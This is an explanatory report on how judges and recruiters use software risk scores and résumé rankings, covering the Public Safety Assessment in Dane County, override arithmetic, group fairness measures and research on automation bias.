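# Human review of AI recommendations in courts and hiring: how reviewers' behaviour and bias change the outcome

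## How courts and employers combine software scores with human decisions

In a semi-automated decision system, software produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, and another person makes the final decision. American courts use such systems when judges decide whether to release an arrested person before trial, and some also use them at sentencing and parole. Employers and recruitment agencies use them to pick a few résumés out of many. The software is the tool, and the judge, recruiter or manager who sees its output and decides is the reviewer. The organisation that builds the tool is the developer, and the court or employer that uses it is the deployer, though sometimes one firm is both.

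The reviewer makes the decision about a defendant or an applicant, and may follow the score, ignore it or weigh it against other factors. The effect of the system therefore depends on the reviewer as well as on the tool.

Scoring systems work in much the same way in courts and in hiring. A formula or a trained model takes input data, such as a criminal record, a résumé or the text of a job advertisement, and produces a score. The score is a prediction, for instance of how likely a person is to miss a court date. A cut-off divides the range of scores, and a rule based on it turns the prediction into a recommendation, which is advice to act. The reviewer sees some version of this on paper or on a screen, makes a decision, and in some cases later learns the outcome. The developer normally decides how the score is calculated, while the organisation using the software tends to choose the cut-off,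 the recommendation and the display. These choices can matter as much to the person being scored as the formula does.

### A defendant and the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a useful example because its formula is public. *Pretrial Risk Assessment Explained* (Hamer, 2019) reports that Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, paid for the research behind it, which ended in 2013 and drew on about 750,000 cases. The PSA uses nine facts about an arrested person, eight on the current charge and criminal record and the ninth on age. It does not use race or gender. It gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of failing to appear in court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

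Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, set out the points:

| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current offence violent, aged over 20 | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence violent, aged 20 or younger | – | – | 3 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior conviction, misdemeanour or felony | 1 | 1 | 1 |
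| Prior convictions of both kinds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One or two prior violent convictions | – | 1 | 1 |
| Three or more prior violent convictions | – | 2 | 2 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| One missed hearing in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Two or more missed hearings in past two years | 4 | 2 | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |

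Each score covers a fixed range of points. For failure to appear, scores of 1 to 6 correspond to 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7 points. For a new arrest, they correspond to 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–13 points. Four or more points in the last column trigger the violence flag.

Dane County, Wisconsin, adopted the PSA in 2017. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe its daily use there in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. Each morning the jail sent over a list of new arrestees. Staff assessors looked up each person in the state's court database and in federal and other records, typed the facts into a program and printed a report. They completed 15 to 30 reports a day. Each report went to a commissioner, the judicial officer who holds first hearings in the county.

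Every jurisdiction calculates the scores the same way, but each writes its own table for turning them into recommendations. In Dane County, the main choice was between a signature bond, where the defendant signs a promise and pays nothing up front, and a cash bond, where the defendant stays in jail until he deposits the money. The table recommended a signature bond if both scores were below 5 and a cash bond otherwise. It also automatically recommended a cash bond for defendants who had a violence flag, faced certain serious violent charges or had been extradited from another jurisdiction. The county has since changed this table, but the points used to calculate the scores have stayed the same.

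Eddie Armstrong, aged 27, came before a commissioner on 25 May 2018 after eleven days in jail. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, he had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The complaint in one case alleged that he had punched his fiancée during a fight. His risk scores were 4 for failure to appear and 3 for a new arrest, with no violence flag.

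The article gives the scores but not the points behind them, which can be reconstructed. A pending charge adds 1 point towards failure to appear and 3 towards a new arrest, and one missed hearing in the past two years adds 2 and 1 respectively. The totals, 3 and 4, convert to scores of 4 and 3, though some other records would produce the same pair. If the assessor counted the fight as a current violent offence, Armstrong had 3 points in the last column, one fewer than the flag requires. Both scores were under 5, so the recommendation was a signature bond.

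A second missed hearing in those two years would have raised his failure-to-appear score to 5 and changed the recommendation to cash bail. If the offence counted as violent, being 20 years old would also have led to that recommendation, because the extra point for youth would have triggered the flag.

Besides the PSA, the commissioner had the prosecution's request for $300 in cash and the public defender's request for a second chance to consider. The commissioner said "I think it's a close call" and followed the PSA. In a typical hearing, which lasts three to seven minutes, the commissioner also has the charges and the police affidavit, and hears from the defence about the defendant's family, work and time living in the county. Facts like these, which are available to the reviewer but not to the tool, are called private information, and they are the main argument for having a reviewer.

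On the same day, a Dane County commissioner set $1,000 cash bail for Cornell Watson, who faced six felony charges, although the recommendation for Watson was also a signature bond. Urban Milwaukee's *Can Data-Driven Pretrial Decisions Fight Bias?* adds that the prosecutor had wanted $3,000. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. Overall, the county's decisions were more lenient than the recommendations. Dane County's *Public Safety Assessment PSA Visualizations* (2021) reports that signature bonds made up 56.81% of recommendations and 70.96% of decisions, while cash bail above $2,500 made up 28.75% of recommendations and 6.12% of decisions. These totals don't show how often decisions differed from recommendations in individual cases, because overrides in opposite directions cancel each other out.

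The way scores are displayed to judges deserves more attention than it usually gets. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), the tool's official rules of use, forbids scoring by hand and requires each report to list all nine factors and the three results separately. Kentucky nevertheless has a version with risk levels such as low, moderate and high, as Stanford Law School (2019) notes. Fresno County in California explains the scores as success rates, such as 89% for the lowest failure-to-appear score. These formats do not change the prediction, but they change what the judge reads, such as "moderate" instead of "3 out of 6". Greiner and colleagues mention a Dane County judge who consulted the printouts when he reviewed bail later in a case, but paid little attention to the violence flag because he did not know how the program calculated it.

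Armstrong came to court two months later with no new arrest. In October he missed a morning hearing because he had mistaken the time, but he turned up that afternoon and the court cancelled a planned warrant. The PSA counts a missed hearing as a failure to appear only when the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so this one probably would not count. Even the outcome, then, depends on a definition. If he had stayed in jail because he could not pay $300, nobody would know whether he would have come back. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for the people whom reviewers release or hire.

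COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts have used at sentencing, is less open. In a case before the Wisconsin Supreme Court, its developer, now named Equivant, refused to disclose the weights, citing trade secrets, and the court allowed the tool's use with precautions. COMPAS may not be much more complex than the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that attempts to reconstruct it point to something like a weighted sum, and that most risk tools in use appear to use older statistical methods. They could identify only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

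### A job candidate and a résumé ranker

Résumé rankers more often use machine learning, and their cut-offs work differently. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes one at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and since 2023 the ranker has given them a list of candidates for each vacancy.

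Suppose a bookkeeper has left her CV in the database and a company advertises for one. The ranker's model takes the text of the advertisement and her CV together and produces a single matching score. It does the same for other candidates. The highest-scoring CVs form the list, and a candidate's place on it is the only recommendation. The ranker has no fixed pass mark like Dane County's. Whether the bookkeeper appears depends on who else is in the database, so the same CV could make the list for one vacancy and miss it for a near-identical one a month later.

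Jobindex trained the model behind the score on the replies of candidates whom its recruiters had contacted about earlier jobs. The training data therefore showed whether people welcomed being contacted, which is related to being good at the job but is not the same thing.

A recruiter picks the vacancy from a queue and sees the list of candidates, with their work experience, education and skills but not their name, photograph, date of birth or gender. The recruiter may then assess the listed candidates, search the database by hand, do both, or skip the list. A manual search may still find a candidate who is not on the list. Otherwise, she is left out without a recruiter having considered her. On average, recruiters view about 106 CVs per job and contact 23 people. Of those contacted, 14.86% replied positively, 13.67% replied negatively, and the rest did not reply. Jobindex does not learn whom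 the companies hire.

In this case, a single company employs the recruiters, and it also chose the model, set the length of the list and designed the screen. Many employers buy the tool instead, and their reviewers may choose from far fewer candidates. In an experiment at the University of Washington, for example, participants saw five résumés with the tool's recommendations and chose three people to interview.

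### Errors and unequal rates

In bail, a false positive means restricting someone who would have caused no harm, and a false negative means unconditionally releasing someone who then causes harm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to both the judge's decisions and the recommendations. Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. If Dane County had set its cut-off at 4 instead of 5, the recommendation for Armstrong would have been cash bail, but so would the recommendations for many defendants who would have caused no trouble. Where the cut-off belongs depends on how bad one thinks each error is, so statistics can't settle it.

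Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is a poor measure of how well a tool predicts reoffending. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen person who reoffended higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. These are clearly better than chance, but the tools' predictions are still far from certain for any one defendant.

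Errors can also fall unevenly on groups, and here the choice of measure decides a good deal. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. Researchers who re-analysed the data found that, of the defendants with a high-risk rating, 73% of the white and 75% of the black ones reoffended. Both findings can be true. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 500 of the first and 250 of the second will reoffend. A tool marks 600 and 300 of them as high risk and is right about 75% in each group. It has caught 90% of the reoffenders in each group as well. But it has wrongly marked 150 of the 500 harmless people in the first group, or 30%, against 75 of 750 in the second, or 10%. In general the false positive rate equals

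p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q × h,

where p is the share of the group that reoffends, q the share of high-risk ratings that prove right and h the share of reoffenders with such a rating. With q and h equal, the group with the higher p must have the higher rate of false positives.

In hiring, where outcome data are even scarcer, the usual measure is the parity ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a common rule of thumb from American employment guidelines treats a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. Kaya and Bogers caution that this threshold may not carry over to Europe, and they compare only candidates with suitable qualifications. The ratio can change at each step of hiring. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men are qualified and the ranker lists 30 of the women and 40 of the men, the ratio is 0.75. It rises to 0.9 if a recruiter then contacts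 18 of the listed women and 20 of the listed men, but falls to 0.5 if the recruiter contacts 12 of the women and 24 of the men.

### How common these systems are

There are reasonable counts for courts. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) that have adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) statewide, along with 148 counties and cities, with adoptions as recent as 2026. The listed places have about 94 million residents, more than a quarter of the country's population. This figure doesn't show how many defendants are assessed, and it comes from the organisation that supports the tool's use. An undated tally, *Where Are PRAI Being Used* (the initials stand for pretrial risk assessment instruments), also covers COMPAS and two other families of tools, and counts 11 states and 178 further counties. Judges may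 not use a tool that their court has adopted. In Dane County, the printouts were available to judges at later bail reviews, but few judges looked at them.

The figures for employers are much less reliable. Kaya and Bogers repeat another source's claim that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use algorithms and AI in hiring, but that figure would include companies whose software only stores and searches applications.

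Establishing how many of these employers have a person review each case is even harder. A human in the loop takes part in every decision, as the Dane County commissioner does. A person who only monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong is sometimes described as "on the loop". For example, a manager might check monthly statistics while software rejects applicants by itself. Even a reviewer in the loop may not exercise independent judgment, because reviewers may rely on the output more than its quality justifies (automation bias). Legal requirements for reviewers also vary.

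According to a figure in circulation, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools say they reject nobody without human review. It comes from Kyra Wilson, lead author on the University of Washington experiment, who attributed it to "one survey" in the university's announcement without naming it. The sample, year and sponsor are therefore unknown, and the employers were describing their own practices. An employer whose recruiters open only the top of a ranked list could also give that answer honestly, because applicants further down never receive a rejection for anyone to review.

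## Why a tool's test results do not settle its effect

Developers test a tool by comparing its predictions with known outcomes, and the AUC is one summary of the result. It describes the predictions but not what a judge does after reading the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi set out a small model that separates the tool's predictions from the judge's response.

### The tool, the reviewer and the decision

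The outcome, Y, might be a missed court date in a bail case. The tool predicts Y from the recorded facts, X, such as age, charges and criminal history. The reviewer also predicts Y, using X, private information (U) and noise (ε), which includes fatigue and cues that carry little or no information, such as a defendant's manner. The tool's prediction is f(X) and the reviewer's is g(X, U, ε), where f and g are two ways of turning information into a prediction. The reviewer then makes the decision, D, which may also serve aims other than prediction, such as deterrence or retribution.

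U and ε can be hard to separate in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put expressions of remorse under U and demeanour under ε, but a commissioner with a few minutes per case can't easily tell remorse from demeanour.

Reviewers have aims besides predicting risk, so an override does not prove that the reviewer disagreed about the risk. A sentencing judge may accept that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend and still impose prison because the offence was grave. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem, and it makes a judge's predictions hard to infer from the judge's decisions.

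The model leads to three separate questions: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided reviewer, and whether decisions improve when the reviewer sees its output. Answering one does not answer the others. A tool may predict better than judges, for example, but change no decisions because judges disregard it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi borrow a comparison with drug trials. Testing the tool's predictions corresponds to phase 1, the earliest safety trials. Comparing the tool with judges corresponds to phase 2, the mid-sized trials against a placebo or current treatment. Measuring the decisions of judges who have the tool corresponds to phase 3, the large final trials. On that analogy, a court that adopts a tool because of its AUC is relying on phase 1 evidence alone.

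Even an accurate tool may add little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the benefit of assistance as the value of the information the tool adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using that information badly. A test on past cases measures neither quantity. A judge who has the criminal record may learn almost nothing from a score computed from the same record, and may even decide worse with it, for instance by counting a missed hearing twice, once from the file and again through the score. In the paper's model, when the person's information and the tool's overlap heavily, either the person alone or the tool alone does better than the two together.

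### What overrides do to accuracy

A one-line formula gives the reviewer's effect when a decision has two options, one of them is known to be right, and all errors are equally bad. Let a be the tool's accuracy, o the share of recommendations the reviewer overrides, and q the tool's accuracy on the overridden cases.

If the reviewer followed every recommendation, the share of right decisions would be a. Overriding a right recommendation produces a wrong decision, which takes away oq. Overriding a wrong one always produces a right decision, since there are only two options, and this adds o(1 − q). So

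system accuracy = a − oq + o(1 − q) = a + o(1 − 2q).

Take a tool that is right in 70% of cases and a reviewer who overrides 30% of its recommendations. In 1,000 cases there are 300 overrides, and the result depends on where they fall:

| Tool's accuracy on overridden cases (q) | Right recommendations undone | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (overrides at random) | 210 | 90 | 580 |
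| 0.50 (break-even) | 150 | 150 | 700 |
| 0.40 (well-aimed overrides) | 120 | 180 | 760 |

With the same tool, test results and override rate, the system can be right 58% or 76% of the time, depending on which recommendations reviewers override. Random overrides lower accuracy because most of the recommendations they reverse were right.

Overrides break even when half of them are correct (q = 0.50), however accurate the tool is. A more accurate tool makes this harder to achieve because there are fewer errors to find. If the share of cases overridden is more than twice the tool's error rate, accuracy falls even when the reviewer catches every error. That limit is 60% of cases for a tool that is right 70% of the time and 20% for one that is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who keeps overriding just as often after the developer improves the tool could therefore cancel the improvement.

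*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) similarly shows that if a tool is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. The formula gives the same limits, at q = 1 and q = 0. So if an employer reports only that its recruiters follow the tool two-thirds of the time, readers learn very little about the quality of the decisions.

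*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally defines reliance by separating how often someone follows advice from how well they tell good advice from bad. These roughly correspond to o and q. Telling reviewers to override less often limits the damage where most overrides are wrong (q above one half), but loses useful corrections where most are right (q below one half). A court that knows only its override rate therefore can't tell whether this instruction would help.

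The easiest assumption to relax is that both errors are equally bad. Suppose a wrongful release is three times as bad as a wrongful detention. Releasing people whom the tool flagged for detention then does more good than harm only if q is below 0.25, meaning the tool was wrong about more than three-quarters of them. Detaining people whom it recommended for release does more good than harm whenever q is below 0.75. The two thresholds swap for someone who thinks a wrongful detention is three times as bad, so two people can agree on all of a court's figures and still disagree about whether its judges' overrides help.

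### Equal recommendations and unequal decisions

A tool can also pass a fairness test that the tool and its reviewer together would fail. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 200 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups. The reviewer releases half of those flagged in group A and a tenth of those flagged in group B, and follows every recommendation to release. The reviewer therefore detains 100 people from group A and 180 from group B, or 10% and 18%. The developer's report that the tool recommends detention at equal rates is correct, but the actual detention rates differ.

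Overrides can also close a gap between groups. If the tool flagged 20% of group A and 30% of group B for detention, and the reviewer released 10% of those flagged in A and 40% of those flagged in B, the detention rate would be 18% in both groups.

Whether the gap between 10% and 18% is unfair depends on who the flagged people were. If half of those in group A but only a tenth of those in group B would have caused no harm, the reviewer corrected a fault in the tool. If the harmless share was the same in both groups, the reviewer was more lenient towards one group. The detention rates would be 10% and 18% in either case, so they cannot show whether the gap is unfair.

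In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe the framing trap, the mistake of failing to model the whole system over which one wants fairness to hold. In their example, a developer guarantees that, at certain cut-offs, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. If judges follow the recommendations only some of the time, the guarantee is weaker in practice. If the judges' overrides themselves depend on race, it may not hold at all.

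Many tools, including the PSA, leave out race or gender as a precaution. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) proves that this can backfire when a person with mistaken beliefs makes the decision. In the paper's model, a reviewer estimates a quantity, such as a test score, for members of two groups. The reviewer at first overestimates the gap between the groups, then revises that belief after seeing the tool's prediction. This prediction is an average from past data, which the developer can calculate for everyone together or for each group separately.

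Here is a case with numbers. The real gap is 2 points and the reviewer believes it is 10. Individual scores vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 10, the reviewer's uncertainty about each group's average has a standard deviation of 5, and the tool has data on 12 people from each group. The expected gaps are:

| Information from the tool | Gap in the tool's predictions | Gap in the reviewer's estimates |
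|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| One average for everyone | 0 | 10 |
| Separate average for each group | 2 | 4 |

The average for everyone corrects the reviewer's idea of the general level, so the estimates for both groups move up or down together and the 10-point gap between them remains. Separate averages for each group give the reviewer information about the gap. The reviewer's new estimate of the gap is a weighted mean of the gap they believed in and the real gap, with more weight on the real gap as the data grow. With 120 people from each group, the estimate would fall to about 2.3 points. If the developer removed group membership from this tool, the gap in the tool's recommendations would shrink from 2 points to 0, but the gap in the decisions would grow from 4 points to 10.

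Gillis and colleagues extend this result beyond the simple case. With enough data, and a reviewer who overestimates the real gap but is still willing to revise that estimate when shown data, the group-specific tool leads with high probability to a smaller gap than the group-blind tool or no tool. It also leads to more accurate decisions. When software decides alone, the developer usually has to trade a smaller gap against greater accuracy, because using group membership makes predictions both more accurate and more unequal.

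The result holds only under narrow conditions. It concerns mistaken beliefs, so it does not cover reviewers who prefer one group or whose beliefs no evidence can change. It also assumes unbiased training data, and criminal records may be biased. The proofs cover numerical estimates. Gillis and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to yes-or-no decisions but have not fully worked out that case. The reviewer must also know which group a person belongs to. A bail commissioner who sees the defendant would know, but a Jobindex recruiter would have to guess because the recruiter's screen leaves out names, photographs and gender.

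Their experiment gives the theory mixed support. They asked 1,241 people online to estimate how test-takers had done on a maths test, given each person's age, gender and education and an average score for similar people. When the average combined men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although the women had done better. When the average was gender-specific, the difference in ratings was indistinguishable from zero. But among men and women of the same age and education, participants who saw the combined average gave similar ratings, while those who saw the gender-specific average rated women higher. Participants apparently misjudged how education relates to maths ability for each gender, rather than thinking less of women as such. The researchers call the results preliminary, and none of the participants were judges or recruiters.

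### Moving a tool, and leaving it in place

One good trial with real reviewers would not settle a tool's effect. Selbst and colleagues describe two further problems that limit how far the results apply beyond the trial.

The portability trap is the assumption that a tool which works in one social setting will work in another. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French generators and light bulbs, which failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villages shared generators or paid for electricity. They think that even two court jurisdictions may differ too much for a system to transfer well. For example, a tool's accuracy could be 0.70 in two neighbouring counties while the formula's o and q differ, and the results of a trial in one county would then be wrong for the other.

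The ripple effect trap is the failure to see that a tool changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it. Before risk scores, a judge might hear a probation officer's view of the defendant and form her own. A score may alter how she sees her expertise, and whether the probation officer's opinion still counts. She might defer to the score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion. At sentencing, a score for dangerousness puts a number on one purpose of punishment, keeping dangerous people off the streets. Selbst and colleagues count at least six others, including rehabilitation and retribution, and fear that judges will neglect these in favour of the purpose that has a number. A test of the score's predictive accuracy would not detect such a change in what judges are trying to achieve.

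### What a developer does not know before deployment

After testing, the developer may know the tool's inputs (X), how it turns them into recommendations (f) and a good deal about the outcomes it predicts (Y), but not who will review its output. Judges differ in how well they use private information, and research on automation bias cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi finds that responses also vary with workload and thinking style. A recruiter with ten open vacancies may treat the top of a ranked list differently from one with two.

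A tool's test results also do not show how the deployer will display the output, or what reviewers stand to lose by departing from it. Kentucky provides unusually clean evidence on both. Judges there already had access to each defendant's risk level when, in June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for these defendants compared with high-risk ones. Part of the rise came from the policy's separate requirement that judges consider the risk levels, which she estimated they had been doing in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for that, she attributes an increase of 30–40% to the recommendation itself, for defendants near the cut-off.

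A validation test would have produced the same AUC the day before the policy and the day after. Albright's explanation is that if a judge follows official advice to release someone who is then arrested again, whoever wrote the advice shares the blame. Her data fit that explanation and count against the alternative that judges only learned something new about risk, though they do not show what any judge was thinking.

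Reviewers also adapt to a tool as they use it, and this may be the hardest of the unknowns to test for. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They divide a tool's total effect into the immediate effect, when someone first uses it, and the habituation effect, the further change that comes from having used it before. Suppose a tool raises the share of right decisions by 6 points on first use, but after some months reviewers have stopped checking it and the share falls by 8 points. The total effect is a loss of 2 points, but a pilot in which every reviewer was new to the tool would have shown a gain of 6.

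Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who lose the tool after long use with people who never had it. It would show whether reviewers had lost or gained skills from using the tool.

### How much a developer can foresee

Before anyone has used a tool, its developers cannot foresee the size of its effect, and often cannot foresee the direction. They can still anticipate some kinds of effect. Selbst and colleagues, whose traps supply much of the argument for this limit, write that several common ripple effects are well documented and that knowing about them in advance can help designers avoid them. For example, groups inside an organisation use new technology to strengthen their position, and people change their behaviour in response to whatever a system measures.

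A court can gather some of the missing information before any reviewer sees a score. It can record the tool's recommendations without showing them to judges and measure how often the judges already decide differently. It can also check whether the judges have useful information that the model lacks. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether people's predictions still carry information about the outcome after accounting for the facts the model uses. If they do, judges could draw on that information when overriding the tool. In bail, the check would be incomplete because of selective labels, meaning that the court can observe whether defendants reoffend or miss court only if they are released.

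Pilots with real reviewers add to what tests of the tool alone can show. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score to show. Applicants with the more favourable score were hardly more likely to get in. Testing the models alone would have shown only that they often disagreed. The result may not predict what happens in other deployments, because the officers had no cut-off or recommendation to follow. The experiment also compared one score with another, so it doesn't show whether having a score at all made a difference.

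A pilot must also last long enough and assign the tool in a way that avoids misleading results. Many trials decide at random, case by case, whether the reviewer sees the tool's output. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the estimate, because reviewers carry habits from assisted cases into unassisted ones. They propose a trial in which some reviewers always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. This design gives a less precise estimate for the same number of reviewers. A large recruitment agency could run such a trial, but a county with two bail commissioners would have too few reviewers.

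After deployment, courts and employers can measure several of the unknowns from override records. The override rate is available from the first week. Measuring the gap in the detention example takes only the recommendation, the decision and the defendant's group, not outcome data. In a pilot with 100 defendants from each group, the tool would flag 20 in each, and the reviewer would release 10 of those flagged in one group and 2 in the other. If the reviewer were treating the groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in seventy. Detecting smaller gaps would take more cases, and explaining any gap would take further inquiry.

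The quality of overrides is harder to measure. Because of selective labels, q can be calculated from records for lenient overrides, where the judge released someone the tool flagged, but not for strict ones. In Dane County, where decisions were generally more lenient than the recommendations, a good part of the overrides should be measurable.

However, the deployer holds these records, and the developer may never see them. Jobindex both develops and deploys its ranker, so it can compare the ranker's lists with the candidates its recruiters contacted. A company that sells a tool to courts depends on its customers for records, but it can build a log of recommendations and decisions into the product and make access to the log a condition of sale. The company would still be unable to foresee some effects. Nobody testing Kentucky's risk score could have known that the state would later attach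 a recommendation to it, or that the recommendation would move bail decisions near the cut-off by a third. Testers could have known that judges would respond to more than the number, though, and a developer with access to the log would notice such a shift within months.

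## Why reviewers defer to software

The Dane County commissioner called Eddie Armstrong's case close and followed the PSA, but the record did not show why the commissioner followed it. The commissioner may have weighed the score sensibly against the lawyers' requests, or may have stopped weighing anything once the report recommended a signature bond. Only the second would be automation bias.

### What automation bias is

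Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its quality justifies, and to stop looking for contrary information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, defines it in nearly the same way and finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The report adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result.

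The words "more than its quality justifies" matter most, because heavy reliance can be justified. Suppose a commissioner has seven minutes and knows nothing useful about the defendant beyond the criminal record. If the PSA predicts missed court dates better than she does, she will make fewer mistakes by always following it than by sometimes overriding it. Her reliance is then justified, although an observer might well call it rubber-stamping.

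Anchoring is the tendency of a number to draw a later estimate towards it, whoever supplied the number. In Cornell Watson's case, the prosecutor's request for $3,000 may have anchored the commissioner, who set bail at $1,000 against the tool's recommendation. A score can have the same effect, so an experiment can attribute the effect to the software only if it shows that a number from a person would have had less influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of software suggestions in pathology, treats anchoring and automation bias separately. It points out that most medical research on automation bias concerns either-or decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug, so less is known about estimates on a scale, where anchoring is easiest to see.

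Inattention produces mistakes similar to those from deferring to software. A tired recruiter may overlook a qualification on a CV whether or not software has ranked the candidates. To measure how many extra oversights the software causes, researchers need to compare recruiters who use it with a group who do the same work without it.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the software missed

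In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes such a comparison, which she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, where they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported landmarks as they passed them on a map, and pressed a button when any of four gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

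The monitor failed to flag six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Missing an event because the software did not flag it is an omission error. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, against 0.18 for students without it. Following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, is a commission error. Students with the monitor made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six. Only one made none, and almost a quarter made all six.

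Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) argued that results like these should cause alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the monitor did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the monitor handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If they had behaved the same way with a worse monitor, it would have done net harm once it failed on more than about a fifth of events.

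Both errors have counterparts in court and in hiring. A commissioner makes a commission error by setting cash bail as the PSA recommends after hearing that the defendant missed court because he was in hospital. A commissioner makes an omission error by releasing someone because the violence flag is absent, without reading about a threat in the police affidavit. Omission errors are probably the larger worry with a résumé ranker, since a recruiter who works only from the list never looks at the people left off it. The comparison is limited because the students had gauges that were always right, while nothing in a courtroom shows whether a prediction will come true.

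In a 2010 review, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both errors to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people give less attention to the one that a usually reliable machine covers. The researchers found this effect in experts as well as beginners. This explanation fits the omission errors well, because people have no reason to look at the gauge when the monitor is silent. One of Skitka's results fits less well. If the monitor freed attention for the other tasks, students who had it should have kept their symbol closer to the target, but they did not measurably do so.

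### What makes reviewers defer

The evidence that reviewers defer to software because they trust it is mixed. Students who thought the monitor made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions committed fewer. (Skitka's text at one point states the second relationship the other way round, but the correlations in her table are negative.) People can also defer to software that they underrate. The students as a group guessed that the monitor was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

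Attitudes also seem to matter for users of recent AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which people reviewed AI suggestions, found that their attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did.

Following advice also saves effort. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the human preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias. Whether people take the shortcut may depend on what they have at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These workers had no stake in the question or knowledge of it, and they earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that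 suited them. Experiments with online workers may therefore overstate how much a judge would defer to software. But experts differ from these workers in both knowledge and motivation, and the count can't separate the effects of the two.

Findings conflict on whether time pressure makes people defer more to software. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2008 study in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. A possible reason is that advice takes time to read and consider. In a short bail hearing, a hurried commissioner could accept the recommendation as it stands, or skip the printout and decide from the charge sheet.

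The remaining cause is shared blame. Students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, the highest in the study. The students reported this feeling after the task, so some may have been explaining their errors to themselves. In a further experiment by Skitka with 144 students, 48 pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as 48 people working alone.

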